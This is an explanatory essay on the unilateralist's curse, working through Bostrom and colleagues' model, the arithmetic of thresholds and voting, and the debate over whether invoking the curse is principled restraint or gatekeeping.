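# Telling principled restraint from gatekeeping when the unilateralist's curse is invoked

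## The argument and the complaint against it

Five laboratories have each worked out how a dangerous virus could spread more easily through the air. The finding would help vaccine designers, but also anyone who wanted to build a weapon. Any of the five can publish without asking the rest. Four decide that the danger outweighs the benefit and keep the finding to themselves. The fifth considers the same benefit and danger, narrowly reaches the opposite conclusion, and publishes, so the finding becomes public despite the other four's caution.

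Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this pattern in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They call it a *unilateralist situation* when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, or block it, whatever the others think. The *unilateralist's curse* is that such a group tends to take the step too often when each member acts on a private estimate of its value. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more that member is likely to have overestimated the step's value.

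The name adapts the "winner's curse" of auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overrated the goods. Unlike bidders, who each want a bargain for themselves, the people Bostrom and colleagues describe all want what is best for everyone. Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

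### The arithmetic

Let V* stand for the true value of publishing, which is negative when publication would do more harm than good. No laboratory observes V*. Each forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate comes out above zero. Write p for the chance that a single laboratory mistakes a harmful publication for a beneficial one. One laboratory holds back with probability 1 − p, all N of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance that at least one publishes is

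P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). A laboratory then publishes by mistake only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that four laboratories all hold back is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about one half, so at least one publishes about 50% of the time. This rises to 58% with five laboratories and 82% with ten, even though each laboratory's own chance of publishing by mistake stays at 16%.

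The same error rate does almost no damage when the step is beneficial. If publishing is worth +1, each laboratory wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but the world loses the benefit only if all five do, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the published article, points out that one mistaken optimist is enough to cause a loss, whereas caution causes one only if everyone makes the same mistake.

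P is the chance that somebody acts, given that the act is harmful, so anyone who quotes it against a particular proposal has already assumed that the proposal is harmful. A person who has to decide needs the chance that the act is harmful, given that somebody wants to do it, and that depends on how common harmful proposals are to begin with. Suppose half of all such findings are worth +1 to publish and half are worth −1. Five laboratories acting alone would publish nearly all the good ones and 58% of the bad ones, so about 37% of the published findings would be harmful. If nine findings in ten were good, the share would be about 6%.

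### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the laboratories are altruistic, want the same thing, and disagree only about whether publishing would bring it about. Their errors are unbiased, meaning as likely to fall below the truth as above it, and independent of one another. The value of publishing does not depend on who publishes. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post on the game theory of the problem, informal discussion tends to leave out another condition, which is that the agents are not fully rational. Each acts whenever its own estimate is positive, without considering what it would imply if no one else wanted to act, and the central result depends on this failure to consider it.

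In any real dispute, it matters a great deal whether the judgments are independent. In the earlier case, where half the findings are worth +1 and half −1, suppose one laboratory favours publication and four object. If all five judged independently, the odds are about 150 to 1 that publishing is harmful. If the four objectors all took their view from a single adviser, their objections count as only one against the one opinion in favour, and the odds are even. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that real agents are likely to have overlapping information and different starting beliefs, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex.

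They treat bias as a separate problem. A habit of optimism makes harmful action more likely even when only one person can act, and a habit of pessimism can cancel part of the curse. On the last assumption, *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about people who campaign for the moral interests of AI systems, argues that value usually does depend on who acts. Organisations that judge badly are more likely both to take a harmful step and to carry it out badly, so the damage is greater than the simple model implies. But if the fifth laboratory is the only one equipped to publish the finding safely, it can learn little from the other four's refusals about the value of publishing the finding itself.

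### Three ways to comply

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* in response to the curse. Under this principle, a person acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by just enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often if everyone did the same. They describe three ways of doing this.

The simplest remedy is to pool information before anyone acts. The fifth laboratory shows the others its reasoning and asks for theirs. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example in which ten organisations each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time. The chance that none of them goes wrong is only about 35%, but if checking by insiders and outsiders cuts each one's error rate to 3%, the chance rises to about 74%. The error rates are invented, though the arithmetic holds for any group whose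 errors are independent. But pooling information takes time, the laboratories may not know of one another, and when the dispute is over releasing information, sharing it may be the act in question.

A laboratory that cannot consult the others can still correct its own estimate. Its choice matters only if the others hold back, so it should estimate the value of publishing assuming it is the most optimistic of the five. Experienced bidders at auction make the same correction when they bid below their own valuation. The correction raises the laboratory's *action threshold*, which is how good a step must look to someone before they should take it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could carry out the full calculation.

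Failing both, a person can defer in action while disagreeing in thought. The fifth laboratory can still believe that it ought to publish, and argue for doing so, but it leaves the decision to a law, a custom, a vote or a designated member of the group. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "Comply in action, defy in thought." Popular summaries leave out some of these distinctions. The EA Wiki, a reference work of the effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), recommends group decisions, deliberation, or a norm of deferring to the "beliefs or actions" of other members. It omits the solitary correction, and Bostrom and colleagues don't ask anyone who takes the third route to defer in belief.

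The argument also applies in reverse. In a *blocking case*, where any one person can veto a step, the most pessimistic person decides and good steps fail too often. The same principle therefore implies that people should use their vetoes less.

### The complaint

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Hornbein (2020) observed that people there bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something. Here, the *invoker* is the person or body that cites the curse, and the *dissenter* is the person who wants to act against the group's judgement. The complaint is that the argument is used mostly by invokers who already have a say over what happens, against dissenters who do not. Hornbein gives no count of cases, and his remark is one member's impression of one online community.

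Still, it is easy to see why the argument might be used this way. To stop the fifth laboratory on ordinary grounds, the other four would have to say what they expect to go wrong, and the fifth could answer them. Someone who invokes the curse can instead grant that the dissenter is honest and able, find no fault in the dissenter's reasoning, and still conclude that the dissenter should hold back, only because the others have. The dissenter has little to say in reply, because the argument would be the same whatever the proposal was. Hornbein wants people who urge inaction to argue from specific harms instead.

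His second objection is that many forces already hold people back: pressure to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment for stepping out of line, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They doubt that universal conformity would have improved the historical record, and they accept that where a group is already biased against acting alone, following their principle would worsen that bias. They also suspect that people remember lone successes better than lone failures, which would make acting alone seem more successful than it was.

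*Against Multilateralism* (2019), an essay that never mentions the curse, adds an economic version of the worry. A rule that everyone affected must approve hinders every act, good or bad, whereas laws and penalties mainly deter harmful ones. The essay grants that fear of powerful people who answer to nobody is rational. It also offers the untested opinion that many technological projects meet resistance because they lack lobbyists and publicists, not because they are unusually dangerous. If that is right, calls for restraint will fall most heavily on people without influential connections.

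The dispute is about whether an appeal to the curse is principled restraint or gatekeeping. An appeal is *principled restraint* if it fits the situation, also binds whoever makes it, and would be withdrawn if the evidence changed. It is *gatekeeping* if it serves to keep a decision with a particular group whatever the merits of the act, whether or not anyone intends that.

### Fit, motive and effect

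People who argue over a particular appeal to the curse tend to treat three questions as one, even though answering one may not settle the others. The questions are whether the argument fits the case, why the person raised it, and how the appeal affects who decides.

Whether the curse applies depends on whether its assumptions match the facts, and even specialists can apply the name to something else. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, presents one of its equations as a formal statement of the curse. The equation describes a developer who trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. The worse that developer expects a catastrophe to be, the more willing it is to move first. This danger may well be real, but it differs from the curse in two ways. The developer rushes because it thinks the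 outcome depends on who gets there first, which the 2016 model rules out. The developer who rushes is also the most frightened party, whereas under the curse the most optimistic party acts.

How well the argument fits a case also depends on the safeguards around the decision. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it applies in practice. He imagines a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch such faults, and one optimist's judgment does not decide the outcome. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where society has no such protection, and his examples are small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

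Whether an objector is sincere is a separate question from whether the objection is right. Suppose one of the four cautious laboratories is preparing a rival paper and would lose credit if the fifth published first. Its objection is then weak evidence. Without it, three independent objections remain against one vote in favour, which in the earlier example still puts the odds at about 28 to 1 that publishing is harmful. The self-interested laboratory is right, though for poor reasons. Someone who invokes the curse sincerely can just as easily be wrong, for instance by citing four objections without knowing that they all came from the same adviser.

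The argument's effect on who decides is a separate issue, and Bostrom and colleagues, who originated the argument, anticipated their critics here. In a section of their 2013 working paper titled "Empowering powerful groups", which has no counterpart in the published article, they imagine mafia bosses who have formed a cartel that any one of them could wreck by leaving. Society does better if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, but bosses who followed the principle of conformity would stay. A note adds that the bosses might sincerely believe they serve the common good, and might follow the principle for that reason. The argument therefore entrenches the cartel even though nobody in the example uses it as a pretext.

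A defender of the principle can make three replies to the complaint, but two of them claim more than its originators did. The first is that the principle raises the bar for action only modestly, so a dissenter with strong evidence may still act. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, however, the bar rises rapidly with the number of people able to act, and even a small group calls for far more caution than a lone decision. The second reply is that the principle favours no particular authority, because many different rules about who decides would remove the excess. The third is that the curse concerns only irreversible acts, which would leave ordinary experiment and dissent alone. Bostrom and colleagues say instead that irreversibility makes the problem worse, and that a milder form remains when an act can be undone. Two tests have become prominent for telling principled restraint from gatekeeping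 in a given case. The *cost-sharing test* is whether the invoker gives up anything under the restraint they urge on others. The *hearing test* is whether anyone examines what the dissenter knows, and whether it could change the decision.

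## How much extra caution the models justify

The first reply to the charge of gatekeeping is that the principle of conformity raises the threshold for acting only modestly. Whether this is right depends on how much better a step must look to one of several people than to someone deciding alone. Simple models give an exact figure, but it varies a great deal with the assumptions.

### Supposing that nobody else will act

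In the earlier example of the five laboratories, suppose that half of all such findings are worth +1 to publish and half are worth −1. The fifth laboratory's estimate is +0.5. If its errors follow the standard normal distribution, publication is about 2.7 times as likely to be good as harmful, given that estimate. A laboratory with this estimate should publish if it is the only one with the finding.

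If four other laboratories can also publish, the fifth laboratory's decision changes the outcome only when all four hold back. It should therefore assume that they have, whatever they actually decided, and estimate the value of publishing in that case.

A laboratory that publishes whenever its estimate is positive holds back 84% of harmful findings but only 16% of good ones, so each refusal counts about 5.3 to 1 against publication. Four refusals together count about 790 to 1. If four such laboratories have refused, the odds shift from 2.7 to 1 in favour of publishing to roughly 290 to 1 that publishing would do harm.

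This is too pessimistic if the other laboratories reason in the same way. They will also require more than a barely positive estimate, so they will sometimes withhold good findings, which makes their refusals weaker evidence against publication. The five therefore need a bar that is right for each of them when all of them use it. In this example it is about 1.14. At an estimate of exactly 1.14, a laboratory's own evidence favours publication by about 10 to 1, which is roughly offset by the refusals of four laboratories using the same bar.

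If all five laboratories adopt this bar, the chance that at least one publishes a given harmful finding falls from 58% to about 8%, but the chance that all five withhold a given good finding rises from almost zero to about 5%. A single laboratory acting alone would publish 16% of harmful findings and withhold 16% of good ones, so five cautious laboratories make both errors less often than one.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proved that a shared rule of this kind is stable. If identical people who cannot communicate all follow the best rule they can share, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone. The proof assumes that they want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and all follow the rule. The last assumption matters a good deal when some of them are more timid than the rule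 recommends.

Auction theorists worked out the same reasoning earlier. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), a paper on auction design, illustrates the mistake with Alice and Bob, who bid for the combined contents of their two wallets. Alice has $30 and expects Bob to have $50, so she naively bids $80. If Bob's wallet is equally likely to hold any sum up to $100, and he bids by the same rule, Alice wins only when he has less than $30. In those cases he has $15 on average, so she has bid $80 for an average of $45. A careful bidder instead bids what she estimates the prize would be worth if she won, which economists call bid shading.

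People find this correction hard to make. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theory paper on such mistakes, reports that construction managers with real bidding experience did no better than students in laboratory auctions. It also cites earlier researchers who found that the error usually shrinks with experience and expected it to be worst where people take part too sporadically to learn. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding may face such a choice only once in a career. A defender of the principle can't assume that people already make the correction.

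### From thresholds to rates of action

In the laboratory example, publication could be worth only +1 or −1. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the bar for steps of any value. In their model the true values follow a standard normal distribution, so good and bad steps are equally common and most are worth little either way. Each person's error follows the same distribution. The best bar T is the estimate at which acting would be worth exactly nothing, given that everyone else's estimate fell below the same bar:

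E(V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates < T) = 0

T rises from 0 for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues describe this increase as "far more cautious", so anyone who calls it modest needs an argument that their paper does not supply.

In one such argument, an estimate of 1 is treated as an expected value of 0.5. Most steps are worth little, so a high estimate is probably partly luck, and in this model the best guess at the true value is half the estimate. Before supposing anything about the others, one of four people should therefore act once the expected value passes 0.5. A step exactly at that bar has about a 76% chance of being beneficial, compared with 50% for a step at a lone person's bar.

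Each of the four people clears the bar about 24% of the time, compared with half the time if the bar were 0. The correction lowers the share of steps on which at least one of them acts from 80% to about 51%, almost the same as the 50% for a person deciding alone. It removes only the extra action that comes from having four people, and each of them can still act alone.

Raising the bar for action helps considerably. Sandberg (2012), in *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message about the then unpublished work, gave rough figures for a group of five, measuring losses against the results of people who knew the true value. If all five act on any positive estimate, they lose about twice as much as one person deciding alone. If they all use the raised bar, they lose about half as much as the lone person, and a majority vote would roughly halve the loss again. Sandberg added that he intuitively disliked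 the conclusion and would have preferred "striking out gloriously individually".

But a group's rate of action can stay the same while each member loses almost all their freedom. This is easiest to see in a game from *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a set of experiments on decisions that one person can impose on everyone. Baldava sets out the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer model built for a course. One of two boxes, A or B, holds a prize. The group opens Box A unless at least one player insists on Box B. Each player privately receives a hint towards one box and is told the chance that the hint is right, which is between 51% and 100%.

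The table shows the results of these rules if hints of every strength are equally common. In the third and fourth columns, every player uses the best shared bar. In the last column, every player insists on Box B after any hint towards it.

| Players able to insist on Box B | Confidence each should require | How often each insists | How often the group opens Box B | How often it does so without the correction |
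|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 51% | 69% |
| 4 | 79% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 40 | 96% | 4% | 51% | almost 100% |

A group of forty careful players opens Box B about as often as a single player would, but each of the forty insists on opening it only one time in twenty-five, while a lone player would do so half the time. This higher bar is worth having because forty players who use it choose the right box about 95% of the time, while forty who ignore it are right only half the time. The increase in caution can fairly be called modest for groups of two or three. For larger groups, "modest" is accurate only as a description of the group's behaviour, since each dissenter has to be much more cautious.

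### What makes the bar rise or fall

The correction depends most on how many other people could actually act. If no other laboratory has the finding, the fifth laboratory's decision always matters. It learns nothing from supposing that the others hold back, because they could not have acted, so the correction is zero. Doubt about whether others can act also reduces the correction. With two people in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the bar falls from 0.54 to about 0.21 if each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other can act, because the other's inaction may be due to inability rather than a low estimate.

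Shared evidence also lowers the bar. If the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rely partly on the same adviser, the bar falls to about 0.39. If they make exactly the same errors, it falls to zero, because two people who always reach the same estimate are in effect one decision-maker.

Whether noisier estimates call for more caution depends on how the bar is measured. If the typical error doubles in size, the bar for two people rises from an estimate of 0.54 to about 1.04. But the expected value at the bar falls from 0.27 to about 0.21, because a noisier estimate is weaker evidence. Halving the errors also lowers the expected value at the bar, to about 0.22, because accurate people can't have overestimated by much even when they turn out to be the most optimistic.

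Armstrong argued that the curse is worse for rare catastrophes, because people have little data, rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. That is right about people who don't correct for the curse. If errors were twice as large, the five laboratories in the original example would release a finding worth −1 about 84% of the time, up from 58%. But it doesn't follow that someone who does correct for it should demand a larger expected benefit.

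High stakes alone don't raise the bar either. In Baldava's model, the best bar is the same whether the prize is one cent or one dollar, because it depends only on the probabilities. A possible harm much greater than the possible benefit does justify caution, but equally for someone deciding alone. Pointing to enormous stakes therefore doesn't show that the curse calls for extra caution.

### Whether existing pressure already supplies the correction

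All these figures assume that people would otherwise act on any positive estimate. Many don't, because of the pressures Hornbein listed, so some or all of the correction may already be in place. Bostrom and colleagues raised this offset argument themselves when they asked how their principle would have performed in the past.

The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The 2013 working paper describes such implications as embarrassing. A note suggests that Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation, since it is unclear that many others could have done what he did, or that everyone involved cared only about the common good. The published article dropped the Galileo example but kept that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

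Suppose that acting alone really has done more good than harm. The working paper offers two explanations, which have different implications for the present. One is that people were too willing to act alone but got lucky. A long run of luck would normally be hard to believe, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that the results may not have been independent. Generations of inventors may in effect have made one large bet on science and won. If luck is the explanation, people today should still adopt the principle.

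The other explanation is that the curse offset scholars' deference to authority. If scholars of the past deferred far too much, the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Where that deference survives, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. In the published article, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win honours for originality and for being first. That is plausible, but they don't measure it, and a scientist who wins prizes for an original theory may still fear for her job if she defies her institution.

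Hornbein went further and concluded that the curse is mostly good. His examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the United States. These admirable acts don't fit the model, which requires shared aims, because the Nazis and slaveholders didn't share their opponents' aims. Another example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, is famous for not raising an alarm after he judged a missile warning to be false. Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands, fits best because they presumably also wanted their patients to live. But Hornbein's heroes were chosen because they succeeded, so the list can't show how often people in their position were wrong.

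Hornbein also held that altruistic people acting alone are at most a minor factor in fields such as weapons technology, where caution is plainly warranted. A case that Bostrom and colleagues describe counts against this. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British atomic project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. If even this case is hard to judge, no one can say with much confidence whether acting alone has been good on balance.

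They also suspect that people remember successes better than failures. That is a reason to distrust the favourable record, but it doesn't show that the true record is unfavourable. They suggest that the successes may have been rarer but more extreme. In that case, most lone acts could have been mistakes while the total effect was still good, because a few very large benefits can outweigh many small losses.

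Another answer to the historical argument is that technology now lets one person affect far more people. Armstrong's example is cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, which he thought most cities could afford. People in earlier ages could have said something similar about gunpowder or the printing press. More precisely, cheap technology increases the number of people able to act, which does raise the threshold for acting. The technology can also increase the harm from a single mistake, which calls for caution whether or not anyone else could act.

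Armstrong doubted that a city would start such a project over the world's objections. Countries already negotiate over shared problems and exchange information and estimates as they do, which reduces the curse even if nobody has heard of it. He also argued that an entrepreneur whose idea everyone else has rejected should expect to fail, but that society may still gain when many people try such ideas. Where institutions like these work, they have already made much of the correction before anyone invokes the principle.

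The model of Bostrom and colleagues gives a rough idea of how existing pressure against acting changes the caution needed. A person under that pressure already requires more than a barely positive estimate before acting, so adding the full correction would make them too cautious. When the pressure falls on other people, their inaction becomes weaker evidence. Suppose that only two people can act. The first should require an estimate above about 0.84 if the other acts on any positive estimate, or 0.54 if both use the same bar. If fear keeps the other person from acting unless their estimate exceeds 2, which happens for only about 8% of steps, the right bar is about 0.10. In a profession that punishes anyone who steps out of line, a dissenter can therefore learn very little from colleagues' inaction.

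Existing pressure against acting is unlikely to match the required correction, because people's fear doesn't grow in proportion to the number of others who could act. Lewis and colleagues found that people sometimes decline to impose a step that looks good because they don't want sole responsibility if it goes badly. This reluctance reduced excess action when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. More often, participants still acted too readily. The finding supports the offset argument for small groups making serious decisions, but it doesn't justify ignoring the curse in general.

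### What an invoker has to state

An invoker who wants to apply the argument honestly has to tell the dissenter who else could act, counting only people who have the finding, have the means to publish it, and have considered doing so. The invoker should also say whether these people judged separately and were free to act on their judgment. The count strongly affects the result. In the two-box game, an invoker who claimed that forty people could act, when only four could, would raise the confidence required of the dissenter from 79% to 96% without finding any fault in the proposal.

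The invoker also has to say how much stricter the standard for acting should be. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends more cautious standards for people who cannot consult others, but acknowledges that this gives them little guidance on how cautious to be. Real disputes seldom allow a calculation, but an invoker can still describe the kind of evidence that would be enough. The four cautious laboratories could tell the fifth to publish only if it is about 90% sure that publication would do good, because five laboratories hold the finding and each judges it separately. The fifth could then dispute the count, question whether the judgments were separate, or show that its evidence meets the standard. In these models, some evidence is always strong enough, however many people could act. An invoker who can't describe any such evidence is asking for a prohibition and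 needs a different argument for it.

Someone who invokes the curse also may not count the same refusals twice. The fifth laboratory needs to be 90% sure because it has already assumed that the other four will refuse, so learning that they have refused does not change that threshold. If the four also share their estimates and reasons, the fifth no longer has to guess what they know. It can combine their evidence with its own and publish if the combined estimate is positive, with no extra margin for the curse.

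## Whom the models tell people to defer to

The second reply in defence of the principle is that it favours no particular authority, since a group can curb lone action in many ways, some of which give nobody lasting power. This is mathematically right, but in a real dispute somebody has to choose the method and decide who takes part, and those choices can settle the outcome.

### Letting the tallest person decide

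Bostrom and colleagues use a deliberately arbitrary rule to show that people can avoid the unilateralist's curse without deferring to a wise authority. Under this rule, only the tallest person able to take a step may decide whether to take it, and does so if it looks worthwhile. The others must refrain even if they disagree.

If the five laboratories followed this rule, the one with the tallest director would decide for the group. It would publish 16% of harmful findings, as any laboratory would on its own, whereas 58% are published when all five are free to publish. Height has nothing to do with judgement about viruses, so the rule helps only because it leaves one chance to make the mistake instead of five. But the group would also withhold 16% of good findings, while five laboratories free to publish would withhold almost none. If good and harmful findings are equally common, the share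 of wrong decisions falls from 29% to 16%.

Hardly anyone would accept such a rule, and it offers no protection if the tallest person is biased. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest more acceptable rules. People can defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, where that would remove the excess. Those able to act can hold a majority vote and abide by the result. If they can't communicate, each can imagine such a vote and act only if a majority would approve.

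An advantage of existing institutions is that people already accept them. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and take outside advice. The procedure had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped. Where no institution exists, people can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

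But an institution can also move the problem without solving it. If every laboratory obeys its own country's law, the country with the most favourable view of publication is the most likely to permit it, so the most optimistic government decides instead of the most optimistic laboratory. The 2016 article also acknowledges, in a sentence not in the 2013 working paper, that following this rule may sometimes mean deferring to biased procedures or agents.

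A vote can do more than remove the excess. If the five laboratories decided by majority, they would publish only about 3% of harmful findings and withhold about 3% of good ones, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. Averaging their estimates would cut both figures to about 1.3%, since a vote ignores how far each estimate is from zero. Both methods would lead to far fewer errors than letting the tallest director decide, because they use what all five laboratories know.

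### Fifteen people and a green light

A simpler example separates the benefit of restraining people from the benefit of combining their views. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each person privately sees a green or red light that indicates whether a step is worth taking and is right 75% of the time. Suppose fifteen people each see such a light, and any of them can take the step. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that half of all such steps are good.

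If each person acts on a green light, a harmful step goes ahead unless all fifteen see a red light. The chance of that is 0.75 to the fifteenth power, or 1.3%, so the group takes almost 99% of harmful steps and misses almost no good ones. Overall it is wrong 49% of the time, which is hardly better than taking every step without looking at the lights.

These people could do better by supposing, as the careful laboratories did, that nobody else will act. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied the same reasoning to juries. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror can prevent a conviction by voting to acquit, just as one person here can take the step alone. A careful juror therefore supposes that all the others have voted to convict.

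Someone sees a green light and assumes that the other fourteen people hold back. If everyone who sees green acts, those fourteen must all have seen red. Each light shifts the odds by a factor of three, and the one green cancels one red. The remaining thirteen reds put the odds at about 1.6 million to 1 that the step is harmful, so the person should hold back.

But if everyone who sees green reasons this way, nobody acts, and the inaction of the other fourteen is no evidence about their lights. A person who sees green then has only that light as evidence. It favours the step by 3 to 1, so the person should act. Neither habit is an *equilibrium*, an arrangement in which nobody could improve the result by changing only their own behaviour.

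There is an equilibrium in between, in which people who see green act only some of the time. Write r for the chance that they do. A person who holds back may have seen red, or may have seen green and refrained, so inaction is only weak evidence against the step. The right value of r makes fourteen cases of inaction just strong enough to cancel one green light:

3 × [(1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r)]^14 = 1

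The 3 is the weight of the person's own green light. Inside the brackets, the top is the chance that another person holds back when the step is good, and the bottom is the same chance when the step is harmful. The solution is r = 0.145, so each person who sees green acts about 15% of the time.

The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives. The last column assumes, as before, that half the steps are good.

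| Rule | Harmful steps taken | Good steps missed | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts on a green light | 99% | almost none | 49% |
| Each person acts on a green light 15% of the time | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One named person decides | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Acting at random does worse here than leaving the decision to any one of the fifteen. In the earlier result, five laboratories with a raised bar did better than one because their estimates differed in strength and the bar picked out the most confident of them. Here all green lights look alike, so only chance can determine who acts. Adding people doesn't help, because as the group grows, its error rate under this rule settles near 31% and it misses slightly more good steps. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the equivalent in their model, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant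 may rise with the size of the jury.

Naming one person to decide works surprisingly well, and in this example the rule needs no enforcement. Suppose the group names the tallest of the fifteen, who then holds back. The others can infer that the tallest saw red, which cancels any green light of their own and leaves the odds even, so none of them has a reason to step in. A group can therefore get from 49% to 25% with an arbitrary rule that everyone understands, without giving anyone broader authority.

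Getting from 25% to 1.7% takes fifteen separate opinions. Someone who invokes the curse and asks a dissenter only to hold back offers the smaller improvement. To get the larger one, the group has to find out what each member thinks, including the dissenter, and decide based on those views.

### When the majority is really one person

The vote is so accurate because the fifteen people make their mistakes independently. If fourteen of them copy a leader instead of looking at their own lights, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, which is 25% of the time.

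A majority vote among fifteen people loses all its advantage over a single person once one of them has seven followers, well before the group becomes unanimous. That leader controls eight votes, so the other seven people can't affect the result, however carefully they judge. A little copying is fairly harmless, since the majority is wrong about 4% of the time when the leader has two followers and about 12% when the leader has four.

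A commenter on Hornbein's post gave the example of a population in which 90% share a religion and take their opinion on some topic from one guru. On a naive reading of the curse, anything the guru favours counts as "multilateral" and anything the guru opposes counts as "unilateral". The remaining 10% may follow many different gurus and still agree that this one is wrong. The commenter cited the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock for the idea that agreement among people who don't usually agree deserves extra weight.

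Suppose twelve of the fifteen people vote according to what one leader saw, a green light, while the other three look for themselves and all see red. The vote is twelve to three in favour of acting. But the group has seen only four lights, one green and three red, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the minority is right. Someone who cites the curse against those three dissenters is siding with the majority even though the evidence favours the dissenters.

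It may still be right to follow a leader who judges better than everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues compare their rules with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that a person normally has authority over others if they would act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following that person's directives than by judging alone. A leader who is right 75% of the time doesn't pass this test if the followers are equally good judges. To match the majority vote of all fifteen, a single authority would have to be right about 98% of the time. An expert has a better claim in smaller groups. Five independent people who are each right 75% of the time, voting by majority, are wrong about 10% of the time, so an expert who is right 95% of the time should prevail over them. But the reason for deferring is then the expert's record, and anyone who invokes the curse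 on that basis should be ready to produce it.

### Who gets a vote

When people can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each of them imagine how a vote would go. This works only if people know something about one another's views, though it seems the most neutral arrangement because nobody has to run it. Someone who sees a green light and knows nothing about the other fourteen should be about 75% confident that a majority would favour the step. Everyone who sees green would reach the same conclusion and act, so the group would again be wrong 49% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues say that the method helps even when the predictions are poor, provided the most optimistic people realise that they are unusually optimistic, but in this example they have no way of knowing that.

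Any vote, real or imagined, also needs a list of voters. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people able to take the step, mainly because they are usually easy to identify. They concede that this list may skew the result, since it leaves out people who lack the means only because they decided long ago that the step was a bad idea.

This can remove the entire benefit of voting. Suppose the fifteen people see their lights before deciding whether to learn the technique needed to act, and only those who see green learn it. Everyone able to act then favours acting, so any vote among them is unanimous, and the group makes as many mistakes as it would without voting.

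The list can also be too narrow for a moral reason. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could each take a step that affects millions of people. Two of the three approve, but almost all of the millions object. It seems better to count the millions. They also mention a list of everyone competent to judge, though someone would then have to decide who is competent. Another proposal would exclude a nation that would ignore the result. They leave the choice between these lists for further discussion. The EA Wiki's entry on the *Unilateralist's curse* advises deferring to other members of the group, but this gives a dissenter no guidance until someone has said who the members are.

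Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers shows how much depends on whom people are told to defer to. The papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Only people with the necessary security clearance could leak them, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of these people didn't think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues find this result awkward and suggest that a wider vote might avoid it, because many outsiders would have favoured the leak. The working paper mentions the American public and opponents of the war around the world.

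The officials' imagined votes are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nobody polled them, and some may have kept quiet only because they feared prison. They had all passed the same government's vetting and accepted the same duty of secrecy, so their views were probably far from independent.

A note in the working paper describes a difficulty with widening the vote. The outsiders didn't know what the Pentagon Papers contained, and Ellsberg couldn't tell them without leaking. For imagined votes, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the person who holds the secret can picture a world in which outsiders know it, and ask whether a majority of them would want it released in the actual world, where most people don't know it.

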